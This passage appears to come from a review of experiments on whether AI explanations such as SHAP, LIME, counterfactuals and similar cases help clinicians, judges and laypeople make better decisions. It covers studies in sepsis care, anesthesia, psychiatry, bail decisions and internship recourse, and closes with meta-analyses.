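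Doctors are also responsible for what they decide. *Assessing Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows* (2026) describes discussions of a tool that calculates how much blood to order for chest surgery. One group stressed that final confirmation and responsibility should stay with the physician. A doctor with that responsibility may want an explanation to justify the decision to colleagues, even if the explanation doesn't change it.

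Many treatment decisions have no known right answer. If a patient with sepsis dies after receiving fluids, nobody can tell whether a drug to raise blood pressure would have saved them. Researchers who study treatment therefore often have to settle for measuring how closely doctors followed the advice.

### Predicting low blood oxygen

Hypoxemia during surgery is a clear outcome because a sensor measures the patient's blood oxygen. Lundberg and colleagues trained their model on data from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Five anesthesiologists then reviewed recorded cases and estimated each patient's risk relative to normal. They judged 198 cases from the information available before surgery, and at 523 moments during surgery they estimated the risk of hypoxemia in the next five minutes. Each doctor had the system's help for about half of the cases, and none judged the same case twice.

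The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case with hypoxemia gets a higher risk estimate than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | Before surgery | During surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anesthesiologists with the prediction and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Model alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The improvement was large and highly significant (p < 0.0001 for both tasks), but no group saw the prediction without the explanation. Copying the model's estimates would have produced an even larger improvement, so the prediction alone could account for all of the gain. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the doctors departed from the model's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. If the explanations were meant to help doctors decide when to depart from the estimate, the explanations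 didn't work well enough.

Lundberg and colleagues estimate that American anesthesiologists could anticipate 2.4 million more episodes of hypoxemia a year with the system. They assume that doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with its help. The estimate relies on five doctors watching recordings, in which hypoxemia followed about a third of the chosen moments. It does not measure what the explanations would contribute.

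An explanation might still help a doctor decide what to do about a risk. The system shows attributions as multipliers of the odds. In one example, a normal pulse multiplied the odds of hypoxemia by 0.75, but low tidal volume (the amount of air per breath), a high body mass index and other factors raised them, and the combined odds were 2.4 times the usual. An anesthesiologist can't change the patient's weight during surgery but can adjust the ventilation. About 20% of the model's risk prediction came from drugs and settings under the doctor's control. The doctors in the experiment didn't have to choose an action, so it didn't test this use.

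### Sepsis advice with and without reasons

Two experiments on sepsis did include a condition with advice but no explanation. Both used the AI Clinician, a system that sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements. For each group, it recommends the doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) that it estimates would give patients the best chance of survival.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribe doses for 12 patients, after four practice cases. For some patients, doctors saw only the patient's data. For others, they also saw one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of five features. The table shows how far the average dose with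 each addition was from the dose doctors chose for the same patients with the data only.

| Added information | Fluid (mL per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The explanation made no measurable difference. The figures ignore the direction of the change and doctors prescribe different doses, so the figures would be above zero even if the added information had no effect. Chance variation would affect both of the last two rows, so they can still be compared. Decision times were also similar (83 seconds with the explanation and 79 without), so some doctors may barely have looked at it.

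On a five-point scale, doctors in training rated the explanation's usefulness 2.2 on average, and senior doctors rated it 2.0. Doctors who found the explanations more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may be a poor way to evaluate explanations for clinicians. Their experiment can't show whether any of the prescriptions were better, because there was no correct dose to compare them with.

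The explanation was also more basic than SHAP. It listed the features on which the patient was closest to the average for the assigned group. It could show a doctor why the AI classed the patient as typical of that group, but not whether a feature was a reason to give more fluid or less.

Sivaraman and colleagues did use SHAP, but again to explain the grouping, not the recommended treatment. Each of their 24 clinicians treated four patients: one without AI advice, one with written advice, one with advice and a SHAP chart, and one with a chart comparing five possible treatments. The clinicians could start or increase the fluids and the vasopressors, reduce or stop them, or leave them unchanged.

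Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with written advice alone (p = 0.018). They also rated the AI's contribution to their confidence 1.08 points higher (p < 0.001), but their confidence in the treatments they chose did not differ significantly between conditions. Clinicians always saw the displays in the same order, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the tool.

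The clinicians' decisions matched the AI's about 42% of the time (10 of 24 decisions) with each of the three displays, and 33% of the time (8 of 24) when they saw no advice. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of SHAP on agreement.

Recordings of the clinicians thinking aloud give a better idea of how the advice influenced them. Seven of the 24 never let it affect a decision. Three either adopted a recommendation in full or rejected it, depending on how sure they felt, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. The other 12 accepted some parts and rejected others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. For example, one would have given fluids first and added the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond.

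Agreement is a crude measure of decisions like these. A clinician who gives the recommended fluids but postpones the vasopressor counts as disagreeing, despite having followed half the advice and perhaps following the rest later. Agreement can also overstate the AI's influence. About 30 of the 72 decisions with advice matched it, but judging by the recordings, clinicians fully changed their decision to match the AI in only 12. Many of the matches probably came from clinicians who had already settled on that treatment.

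### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Expert opinion can substitute for a known right answer. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, had five psychopharmacologists, specialists in psychiatric drugs, rate 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients. A drug scored 1 if the experts most often rated it the "best choice", 0.5 if they most often rated it fair and 0 if poor. The 220 participants, mostly psychiatrists, then chose drugs for these patients, with recommendations in 12 scenarios and without them in five.

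The recommendations were simulated, and a third of them were deliberately wrong. Each came with no explanation, a placebo, four features of the patient's history, or rules of thumb for prescribing. The placebo was only a statement that the recommendation used the patient's diagnosis codes. Clinicians' average score was 0.357 without a recommendation, and the table shows their average scores with one.

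| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations led to worse choices, and scores were lowest when the recommendation came with a list of patient features. Jacobs and colleagues report a significant drop in that condition (p = 0.004), but only relative to no recommendation at all, so the drop combines the harm from the wrong advice with any harm from the explanation. Scores were 0.036 lower for wrong advice with features than for wrong advice without an explanation, which is only about one standard error if we treat the answers as independent. The experiment is good evidence that the features didn't protect clinicians from wrong advice, but weak evidence that they made it more harmful.

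Clinicians had enough information to catch at least some of the errors. For a patient with hypertensive heart disease, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which published guidelines list as a less preferred choice for such patients. The rules of thumb gave reasons for and against drugs based on a patient's symptoms and other illnesses, so they were closer than a list of features to the decision a clinician has to make. Scores after wrong advice were highest with these rules, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

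The type of explanation did not significantly affect clinicians' confidence or how helpful they found the recommendation. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5), so they may have had some sense of which ones were wrong.

Overall, clinicians scored 0.356 with recommendations and 0.357 without. Always choosing the recommended drug would have scored 0.667, so unlike the anesthesiologists, they missed most of the possible gain. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians who reported more familiarity also rated the advice as more useful, were more confident and scored lower. They may have been overconfident, but careless respondents to an online survey would produce the same pattern if they picked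 high answers on every scale.

Clinicians seem to have been much more willing to follow predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. In a thesis that tested SHAP and a tree-based explanation, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed the model in 86% of cases, although only half of its predictions were correct. Even if they followed every correct prediction, they must have followed at least 72% of the wrong ones. They rated SHAP as easier to understand and more helpful than the tree-based explanation. But the 86% figure comes from predictions with explanations, so we can't tell from it whether clinicians would have followed fewer wrong predictions without them.

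### When more weight on the advice helps

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians prescribed for six patient scenarios in a physical simulation of intensive care. They changed the dose of fluids, vasopressors or both in 46% of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. These changes may be improvements or mistakes, depending on whether the advice was better than the doctor's first choice.

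Suppose the best dose of fluid for a patient is 500 mL and the doctor first chooses 300 mL. The table shows how far the final dose would be from the best one, in mL, for different advice and weights of advice.

| Advice | Weight 0 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.75 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 mL | 200 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| 800 mL | 200 | 50 | 175 | 300 |
| 100 mL | 200 | 300 | 350 | 400 |

An explanation that raised the weight from 0.5 to 0.75 would improve the dose in the first row and worsen it in the other two. Adopting the advice completely helps only when the advice is closer to the best dose than the doctor's first choice was. Moving part of the way can help even when the advice is worse, as in the second row, because the errors in the doctor's choice and the advice are in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

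Something similar holds on average over many patients. If the doctor's errors and the AI's errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the weight that minimises the average squared error is

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{doctor}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{doctor}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{AI}}^2},$$

where σ² is the average squared error of each. The best weight is above 0.5 only if the AI is more accurate than the doctor's first judgement. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the average squared error only if *w*\* is above 0.6, which requires the doctor's average squared error to be more than 1.5 times the AI's.

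The hypoxemia model was more accurate than the anesthesiologists, so giving its predictions more weight would probably have helped. For sepsis, nobody knows how large the doctors' or the AI's errors are, so an explanation that moved doctors closer to the AI's dose could help patients or endanger them.

Doctors who would prescribe different doses can still agree that some doses are unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes an experiment in which physicians examined a mannequin in six simulated cases of sepsis and received safe or unsafe advice. In a pilot, doctors agreed with the researchers 93% of the time on whether the advice was safe. With this approach, researchers don't need to know the best dose to measure whether explanations help doctors reject dangerous advice.

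### Checking a prediction against physiology

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a review of research on hospital staff's views, found that staff wanted explanations mainly to check predictions and guide decisions. How readily they accepted a system depended partly on whether its output fitted existing clinical knowledge.

In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, an intensive-care clinician saw low blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory measure used to assess the kidneys, on the SHAP chart. The clinician couldn't see why a low value would be a reason to start fluids rather than vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Another had assumed that the recommendation depended on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and was surprised to find urea nitrogen on the chart instead. That clinician described putting extra mental effort into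 guessing where the recommendation came from.

The chart could not have answered either clinician's question, because it showed only why the AI had put the patient in a particular group. The system chose the treatment based on the outcomes of past patients in that group. A clinician who rejects the advice because urea nitrogen is no reason to give fluids may be mistaking a reason for the grouping for the reason fluids were recommended.

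Several doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment also said that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that one reason to use AI is that it can find patterns in large datasets that doctors don't see, but doctors are unlikely to be persuaded by an explanation that relies on such a pattern. Doctors who check explanations for plausibility may therefore reject some of the predictions they could learn most from.

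Implausible attributions give a doctor a reason to investigate a prediction, but plausible ones are weak evidence that it is right. For example, if a model predicts a high risk for an elderly patient with low blood pressure, the attributions will probably look sensible whether or not the patient gets worse.

Doctors may not do the check for every patient. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of HIV care, one clinician expected to open the explanation only when the predicted risk conflicted with their own impression. This saves time, but if the clinician and the model make the same mistake, the clinician won't open the explanation. Some of the heart specialists and other professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) similarly wanted a quick SHAP chart by default, with more detail available if a prediction seemed unconvincing.

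The explanation a doctor sees can also depend on the software. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), which reports interviews with critical-care clinicians in Australia, examines what happens when different methods explain the same prediction differently. A doctor checking whether a prediction is plausible could then accept it with one method's explanation and reject it with another's. The review of hospital staff's views also found that staff considered some features of a typical SHAP chart confusing, namely decimals, negative values and numbers that don't add up to 100%.

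### Features that predict without causing

Expert knowledge can also make a misleading attribution more convincing. Lundberg and colleagues found that low carbon dioxide in a patient's exhaled breath was associated with a higher risk of hypoxemia. They suggest several possible reasons, including inadequate ventilation, a blocked airway, chronic lung disease and too much ventilation. These problems need different responses, and an attribution to low carbon dioxide is compatible with all of them. An anesthesiologist who quickly thinks of one explanation may stop looking for the others.

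Attributions for treatments are especially easy to misread, because doctors choose treatments in response to the patient's condition. Lundberg and colleagues' model predicted a higher risk of hypoxemia at low oxygen settings, as expected, but the risk also rose at high settings. The researchers suspect that other differences between patients explain this rise. Anesthesiologists presumably give more oxygen to patients they are already worried about, so turning the oxygen down would lower the predicted risk but endanger the patient.

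The same problem occurs in longer-term care. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* (2026) used SHAP with models of how patients respond to GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. It warns that influential features may be markers of severe disease or complex treatment rather than causes of a poor response. For example, patients who take several diabetes drugs may respond less well because their disease is more advanced, so stopping one of the drugs wouldn't necessarily help.

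A feature can also have a small attribution because the model gets the same information from correlated features. Before surgery, the predictions of Lundberg and colleagues' model depended strongly on which of the two hospitals a patient was in, because one was a trauma centre with sicker patients. During surgery, the hospital hardly affected the predictions, presumably because the patient's vital signs carried the same information. The trauma centre's patients were still sicker, so a doctor would be wrong to conclude from the small attribution that the difference between the hospitals was unimportant. Central venous pressure may likewise have been missing from the sepsis chart because other measurements carried similar information, or because the chart had room for only five variables.

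### From recorded cases to live care

SHAP is now common in research on medical prediction, but few researchers have tested how it affects care. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (2026), a systematic review of sepsis models, found 64 studies that reported an explanation method, most often SHAP. Most ranked features for the model as a whole, and few connected the explanations to treatment decisions, clinicians' behaviour or use on the ward. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026), a review of research up to March 2026, lists the lack of prospective trial evidence among the field's critical gaps.

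Zhongshan Hospital in China has used a model that recommends insulin doses and explains them with patients since December 2022, according to *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. To test the explanations, the model's developers had eight clinicians choose doses using the records of 40 patients, with no AI, with the recommended dose alone, and with the dose and its explanation. This design can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation, but a panel of experts, rather than patient outcomes, determined which doses counted as correct.

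Explanations have helped clinicians in some experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of many kinds of AI, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. In one of the 11, researchers varied whether the advice was right, and clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice than those who didn't. That study and two others of the 11 also reported problems such as overreliance or confirmation bias, which were more likely when clinicians found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time.

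## Attributions compared with counterfactuals and similar cases

A doctor who doubts a prediction may want to know what would have changed it, or what happened to earlier patients like this one. Attributions don't show either directly. Counterfactual explanations show the first by describing a change to the case that would change the prediction. Example-based explanations show the second by presenting similar past cases, usually with their outcomes.

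### One defendant, three displays

Suppose a model estimates a 24-year-old defendant's risk of reoffending at 68% and classifies anyone above 50% as high risk. The average predicted risk is 45%. The table shows what a judge might see with each display.

| Display | Content | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Four prior convictions +14 points, age +9, felony charge +3, no juvenile record −3 | Which features moved the prediction away from the average? | How far a feature would have to change to make him low risk |
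| Counterfactual | Low risk if he had one prior conviction | What would change the prediction? | How much each feature contributed, and which other changes would also work |
| Similar cases | Two men aged 23 and 25 with four prior convictions, both classed as high risk, neither of whom reoffended | What happened to people like him? | How the model reached its prediction, and whether these two men are typical |

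Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, define a counterfactual as the solution to

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y',$$

where *x* is the actual case, *f* is the model, *y'* is the other classification and *d* measures how different two cases are. The solution depends on *d*, because someone has to decide whether three fewer convictions is a smaller change than being 14 years older. Some software therefore offers several counterfactuals.

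The outcomes of similar cases add new evidence about whether the defendant will reoffend, which attributions and counterfactuals do not. The chance that neither of two similar men reoffends is about 10% (0.32²) if the true risk for such men is 68%, and 36% (0.6²) if it is 40%. Two such outcomes therefore favour the lower figure by about 3.5 to 1. This is modest evidence, and a model trained on those two men in principle already reflects their outcomes. Similar cases are most useful where the model fits a group poorly.

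### Similar cases as a warning

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with similar cases. Half of the 26 participants, most of whom knew machine learning well, predicted incomes from census data. The other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then again with the model's predictions, eight with LIME attributions and eight with the two most similar training cases. Participants saw the model's prediction and the true answer for each similar case. The researchers included extra errors, so the model was right on only 62.5% of the cases.

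The rates below come from adding up the reported counts. In the rows without help, "followed" means only that the person's answer matched a prediction they hadn't seen.

| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no help | 73% | 59% | 61.1% |
| Income, LIME | 86% | 82% | 60.6% |
| Income, similar cases | 91% | 62% | 71.1% |
| Professions, no help | 68% | 53% | 60.0% |
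| Professions, LIME | 89% | 77% | 64.4% |
| Professions, similar cases | 85% | 51% | 71.2% |

People followed both right and wrong predictions more often when they saw LIME attributions. When they saw similar cases instead, they followed right predictions more often but agreed with wrong ones about as often as they would have through chance and their own judgement.

Most of this advantage on the income task came from one conspicuous signal. For 13 of the 39 wrong predictions, the model had also been wrong about both similar cases. This never happened with the 65 right predictions. Participants rejected 11 of those 13 wrong predictions, but only 4 of the other 26. (Wang and Yin's nearest-neighbour display used only cases that the model had classified correctly, so it couldn't give this warning.)

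From recordings of participants thinking aloud, Chen and colleagues identified three ways in which people used their intuition to override the model:

- They had a strong view of the answer. One participant believed that truck drivers earn good money and ignored a prediction that contradicted this.
- They used their beliefs about the features to find fault with the explanation. With similar cases, this meant judging whether the cases were really alike and whether the differences mattered.
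- They noticed a sign that the prediction was unreliable, such as two wrong predictions for similar people.

LIME interfered with the first way of overriding the model. In eight instances, participants had judged an income correctly on their own and then accepted a wrong prediction with LIME. In five of these, they said their intuition was weak and deferred to the model. LIME supported the second way, but not reliably. Some people rejected right predictions over minor disagreements, such as a bar for occupation that seemed too short. The third way was rare with LIME because few participants noticed when the bars nearly cancelled out.

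The experiment was small and had no condition in which participants saw only the prediction. The gain from similar cases over no help was borderline for income (p = 0.07) and significant for professions (p = 0.04).

Participants with similar cases did better than either the model or people alone, which is rare in this field. But this result depends on the extra errors. On ordinary cases, the models were right 80.8% and 75.4% of the time. If participants followed right and wrong predictions on those cases at the same rates as in the study, they would be right about 81% and 76% of the time, almost the same as the models alone.

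Participants didn't recognise which display helped them more. Eleven preferred LIME and ten preferred similar cases, but seven of those who preferred LIME had done better with similar cases.

### SHAP and counterfactuals for the same defendants

Counterfactuals could help people notice that a prediction depends on something trivial, even though they don't include outcomes. In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) compared counterfactuals with SHAP and with the model's score alone. They asked 559 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to each rate, from 0 to 10, the risk that 30 defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. The model used six features, such as age and prior convictions. Participants also saw each defendant's race and gender, which the model didn't use.

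One group saw only the profile and another also saw the model's score. Four more groups saw the score with one of these explanations:

- complete SHAP, which listed the features that raised the risk and those that lowered it, in order of importance;
- selective SHAP, which gave only the most important feature in each direction;
- diverse counterfactuals, three altered profiles that would move the defendant between high risk and low or medium risk, with changes to any of the six features;
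- selective counterfactuals, which could change only age, prior convictions and whether the charge was a felony.

Ibrahim and colleagues scored each answer as Green and Chen had, by subtracting the squared error from 1. They then calculated how much of the distance between unaided people and the model each display closed:

$$\text{gain}_t = \frac{S_t - S_B}{S_R - S_B},$$

where *S* is the average score in condition *t*, in the profile-only baseline *B*, or for the risk model *R*. A gain of 0 means people did no better than without help, and a gain of 1 means they did as well as the model. To measure the model's influence on a single answer, they used Green and Chen's formula,

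$$\text{influence} = \frac{p - b}{r - b},$$

where *p* is the person's answer, *r* is the model's and *b* is the average answer that the baseline group gave for the same defendant.

Participants saw different defendants, so the model was more accurate or fairer for some participants than for others. The last three columns show whether participants noticed this, where "Yes" means a statistically significant relationship.

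| Display | Score | Gain | Rated accuracy matched actual accuracy | Rated fairness matched actual fairness | More accurate model had more influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 0.76 | 0.56 | No | No | Yes |
| Diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 | No | No | Yes |
| Complete SHAP | 0.76 | 0.54 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Selective SHAP | 0.75 | 0.47 | No | No | Yes |

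None of the explanations significantly improved predictions over the score alone, and all four gains were slightly smaller than the gain from the score alone. The model alone scored 0.80. Even the aided participants did little better than the 0.75 that someone would have scored by answering 5 out of 10 for every defendant, whatever happened to the defendants.

The displays seemed to help with different things. People could tell how accurate the model had been only if they saw diverse counterfactuals, and how fair it had been only if they saw complete SHAP. Fairness was measured by the difference in the model's false positive rates for Black and white defendants. In every condition, people's confidence did not match their performance, and they gave a fairer model no more influence than a less fair one.

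The evidence for these differences is weak. The two results that separate the displays come from 20 tests (five conditions, each tested for confidence, rated accuracy, rated fairness and the influence of a fairer model), and chance alone would produce about one positive result in that many tests.

When the model's score was a false positive or false negative, people shown diverse counterfactuals also made better predictions than people shown the score alone. But their predictions were no better overall, so they probably did somewhat worse when the model was right. Trusting the model less in every case would produce both effects.

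In every condition, participants lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones. The difference ranged from 0.15 with the score alone to 0.59 with diverse counterfactuals. Some participants wrote that they were correcting for bias they expected in the algorithm. However, no explanation significantly reduced the gap between Black and white defendants in participants' own false positive rates.

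Participants complained more specifically about the counterfactuals than about SHAP. One objected that they showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Others found the altered profiles too far-fetched, with extreme ages or long lists of convictions. The profiles were this extreme because the software generated them at random instead of searching for the closest one. But a counterfactual could also expose odd behaviour in the model. One participant noticed that the model would have given a lower score to a defendant with more juvenile charges, which a SHAP list doesn't show.

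### Judges who ignored the counterfactuals

Yacoby and colleagues found that judges, unlike laypeople, did not take the altered profiles as information about the model. They interviewed eight sitting state judges, who averaged 16 years on the bench, while the judges decided invented cases. All eight already used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine facts about their age, charge and record. Local rules then turn the scores into a release recommendation.

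The judges first decided each case with the recommendation. They then saw single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, such as one fewer missed court date, and could revise their decision.

At first, the judges took the changes as facts. Some asked what the new pending charge was, and others couldn't see how the same defendant could have both a better and a worse record. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored the changes because nothing about the actual defendant was different. The last four judges had a longer, interactive training session, and nearly all could explain what a counterfactual was, but they responded the same way.

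Yacoby and colleagues think legal training may explain this. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently, but not how a tool would have scored a defendant with a different past. The initial confusion is itself worrying, because a judge could detain someone for a conviction that exists only in the explanation.

One judge did suggest two uses. If one small change moved the recommendation several steps, the judge would question the tool. If the recommendation depended on an old missed court date, the judge might ask in court whether the defendant's life had changed since. The second use fits the judges' usual work well because it leads them to facts the tool doesn't have.

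The interviews can't show whether judges would have used SHAP better. The judges had also committed to a decision before they saw any explanation, which may have made them less willing to change it.

### Catching errors or rejecting more predictions

*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports a more favourable result. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients lifting a cup to the mouth. They assessed how far the patient could move and whether other joints were compensating, first on their own and then with the assessment of a model that used measurements such as joint angles. One display charted the three most important features according to SHAP, and the other added written counterfactuals to that chart. With each display, the model was right on three cases and wrong on five.

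Lee and Chew report the difference between the displays instead of a rate for each. They say counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%, but that figure is the net increase in correct decisions (29 of 136). The table divides their counts by the number of right or wrong outputs, following the earlier definitions of overreliance and underreliance.

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople |
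|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs followed (overreliance) | 11 fewer of 35 (−31 points) | 28 fewer of 50 (−56 points) |
| Right outputs rejected (underreliance) | 6 more of 21 (+29 points) | 4 more of 30 (+13 points) |

Therapists who saw counterfactuals rejected more of the model's correct outputs and more of its wrong ones, by nearly the same amount. This improved their accuracy because the model was wrong in most of the cases. If they responded the same way to a more accurate model, counterfactuals would make them less accurate once the model was right more than about 52% of the time. For laypeople, that threshold is about 81%.

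Even these differences may overstate the effect. For cases where the model was wrong, Lee and Chew also compared people's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, before and after they saw its output. Scores fell by 8.6 points for therapists and 18.0 for laypeople with SHAP alone, compared with 2.8 and 14.0 with counterfactuals. These drops differ by only four to six points between the displays, far less than the final decisions do. People may therefore have been doing better in the counterfactual condition before they saw any explanation, perhaps because the cases were easier.

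Participants trusted the system less with counterfactuals (45 out of 100, compared with 74), and the lower rating was closer to the system's record of three right answers in eight. They also took 75 seconds per case instead of 57 and found the system more frustrating.

When a model is usually better than its users, an explanation can help by making them follow the model more. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Dutch house prices. Each of the 236 participants saw predictions either without an explanation or with SHAP values, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. A point counterfactual might be that the predicted price would be 50,000 lower if the living area were 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual would give a range for the living area, such as 90 to 100 square metres.

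In the first 20 trials, participants estimated prices with the model's help. Only the interval group was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations (p < 0.05). The point counterfactual (p = 0.08) and SHAP (p = 0.16) groups were also more accurate, but not significantly. Röber and colleagues describe intervals as superior to the other explanations, but they found no significant differences between the three types. Their data are compatible with a smaller benefit from SHAP.

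In the next 20 trials, participants saw only the house. No group was significantly better at estimating its price or guessing the model's prediction, so people had apparently not learned much about the model. In the last 30, they chose between their own estimate and the model's. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but the difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Choosing the model was generally wise, because people made larger errors on their own. The experiment didn't test whether intervals help people recognise the houses that the model prices badly.

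### Rejected applicants who want a different answer

A rejected applicant who plans to apply again needs to know how the model will respond to a change, even if its predictions are inaccurate. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, found that counterfactuals can also mislead, although they seem well suited to this purpose.

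In three experiments with about 100 participants each, people acted as career counsellors for students whom a model had rejected for internships. They chose up to four courses to improve a student's skills. The student was short of money, so the new application had to succeed, and as soon as possible. The model's inputs included neither this urgency nor the dates of the courses.

Upadhyay and colleagues used reason codes, a ranked list of the three most important skills, as the comparison in every experiment. The attributions were bars showing each skill's weight in the model, like a SHAP chart but not specific to the student. The last column counts only successful applications in cases where following the explanation directly would take three semesters although two were enough.

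| Experiment | Explanation | Applications accepted | Average semesters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.47 |
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.90 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.52 |
| 2 | Attributions | 81.0% | 2.62 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.36 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.95 |

Showing participants one counterfactual didn't significantly raise the acceptance rate, and most of them copied its suggestion even when that delayed the student by a semester. More participants looked for a faster combination of courses when they were shown reason codes. Their plans took slightly longer with attributions than with reason codes, perhaps because they saw a long bar for the top skill and decided to wait for that course.

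Two counterfactuals clearly raised the acceptance rate. They took more semesters than reason codes when neither suggestion fitted the timetable, but fewer when one did (2.13 against 2.34). Which explanation is better therefore depends on how serious a failed application is. A student who can't risk another rejection might prefer the slower, safer plan. In each experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative explanation to reason codes.

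A ranked list worked fairly well here partly because every course improved the student's chances. Applicants often don't know which way or how far they need to change a feature. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), counterfactuals helped people work out how to get a different decision, while Shapley explanations made them wrongly believe they knew enough to do so. The same results suggest that counterfactuals may make people worse at predicting the algorithm's other decisions. But in *Features of Explainability* (2022), people predicted a system's decisions better with counterfactuals than with no explanation, and slightly better than with causal explanations.

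## What pooled analyses of the experiments find

Small experiments on explanations often contradict each other, including those on whether counterfactuals help people predict an algorithm's output. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate and gives the more precise ones more weight. The meta-analyses so far agree that people decide better with a prediction and an explanation than with no help, but the explanation adds little benefit beyond the prediction alone.

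### Effects on a common scale

To combine experiments with different tasks, researchers divide each difference in performance by how much individual participants vary:

$$g \approx \frac{M_{\text{explanation}} - M_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

*M* is a group's average accuracy and *s* is the standard deviation of individual people's accuracy. Hedges' *g*, the usual version, adds a small correction for small groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

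The measured effect of an explanation depends heavily on the comparison group. For the income task of Alufaisan and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) uses accuracies of 73% for people given a prediction and an anchor rule, 70% for those given the prediction alone and 64% for those given no help, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The effect of giving people both the prediction and the rule is therefore 0.78 standard deviations compared with no help, but only 0.28 compared with the prediction alone.

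### The largest comparison with predictions alone

Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 reports in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (XAI is short for explainable AI). Haag included only classification tasks, and only experiments in which each participant saw one kind of display, because practice with one display can affect results with the next. These rules exclude the house-price experiments and both experiments with the merchant's fraud analysts.

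Predictions with explanations improved people's accuracy by a pooled 0.52 standard deviations over no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76; 38 comparisons, about 4,589 participants). Adding explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations over the prediction alone (0.01 to 0.16, p = 0.02; 68 comparisons, 7,706 participants). If the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, these gains are roughly five points and one point.

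Both figures combine results from tasks using tables, text and images. Judging by Haag's descriptions of the tasks, about ten of the 27 reports used tabular data, eight used images and six used text. The others combined these or are hard to classify. Some participants, for example, decided whether a photographed mushroom was edible or whether a hotel review was fake. Haag split the results by explanation type and by risk of bias, but not by kind of data.

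| Comparisons with the prediction alone | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
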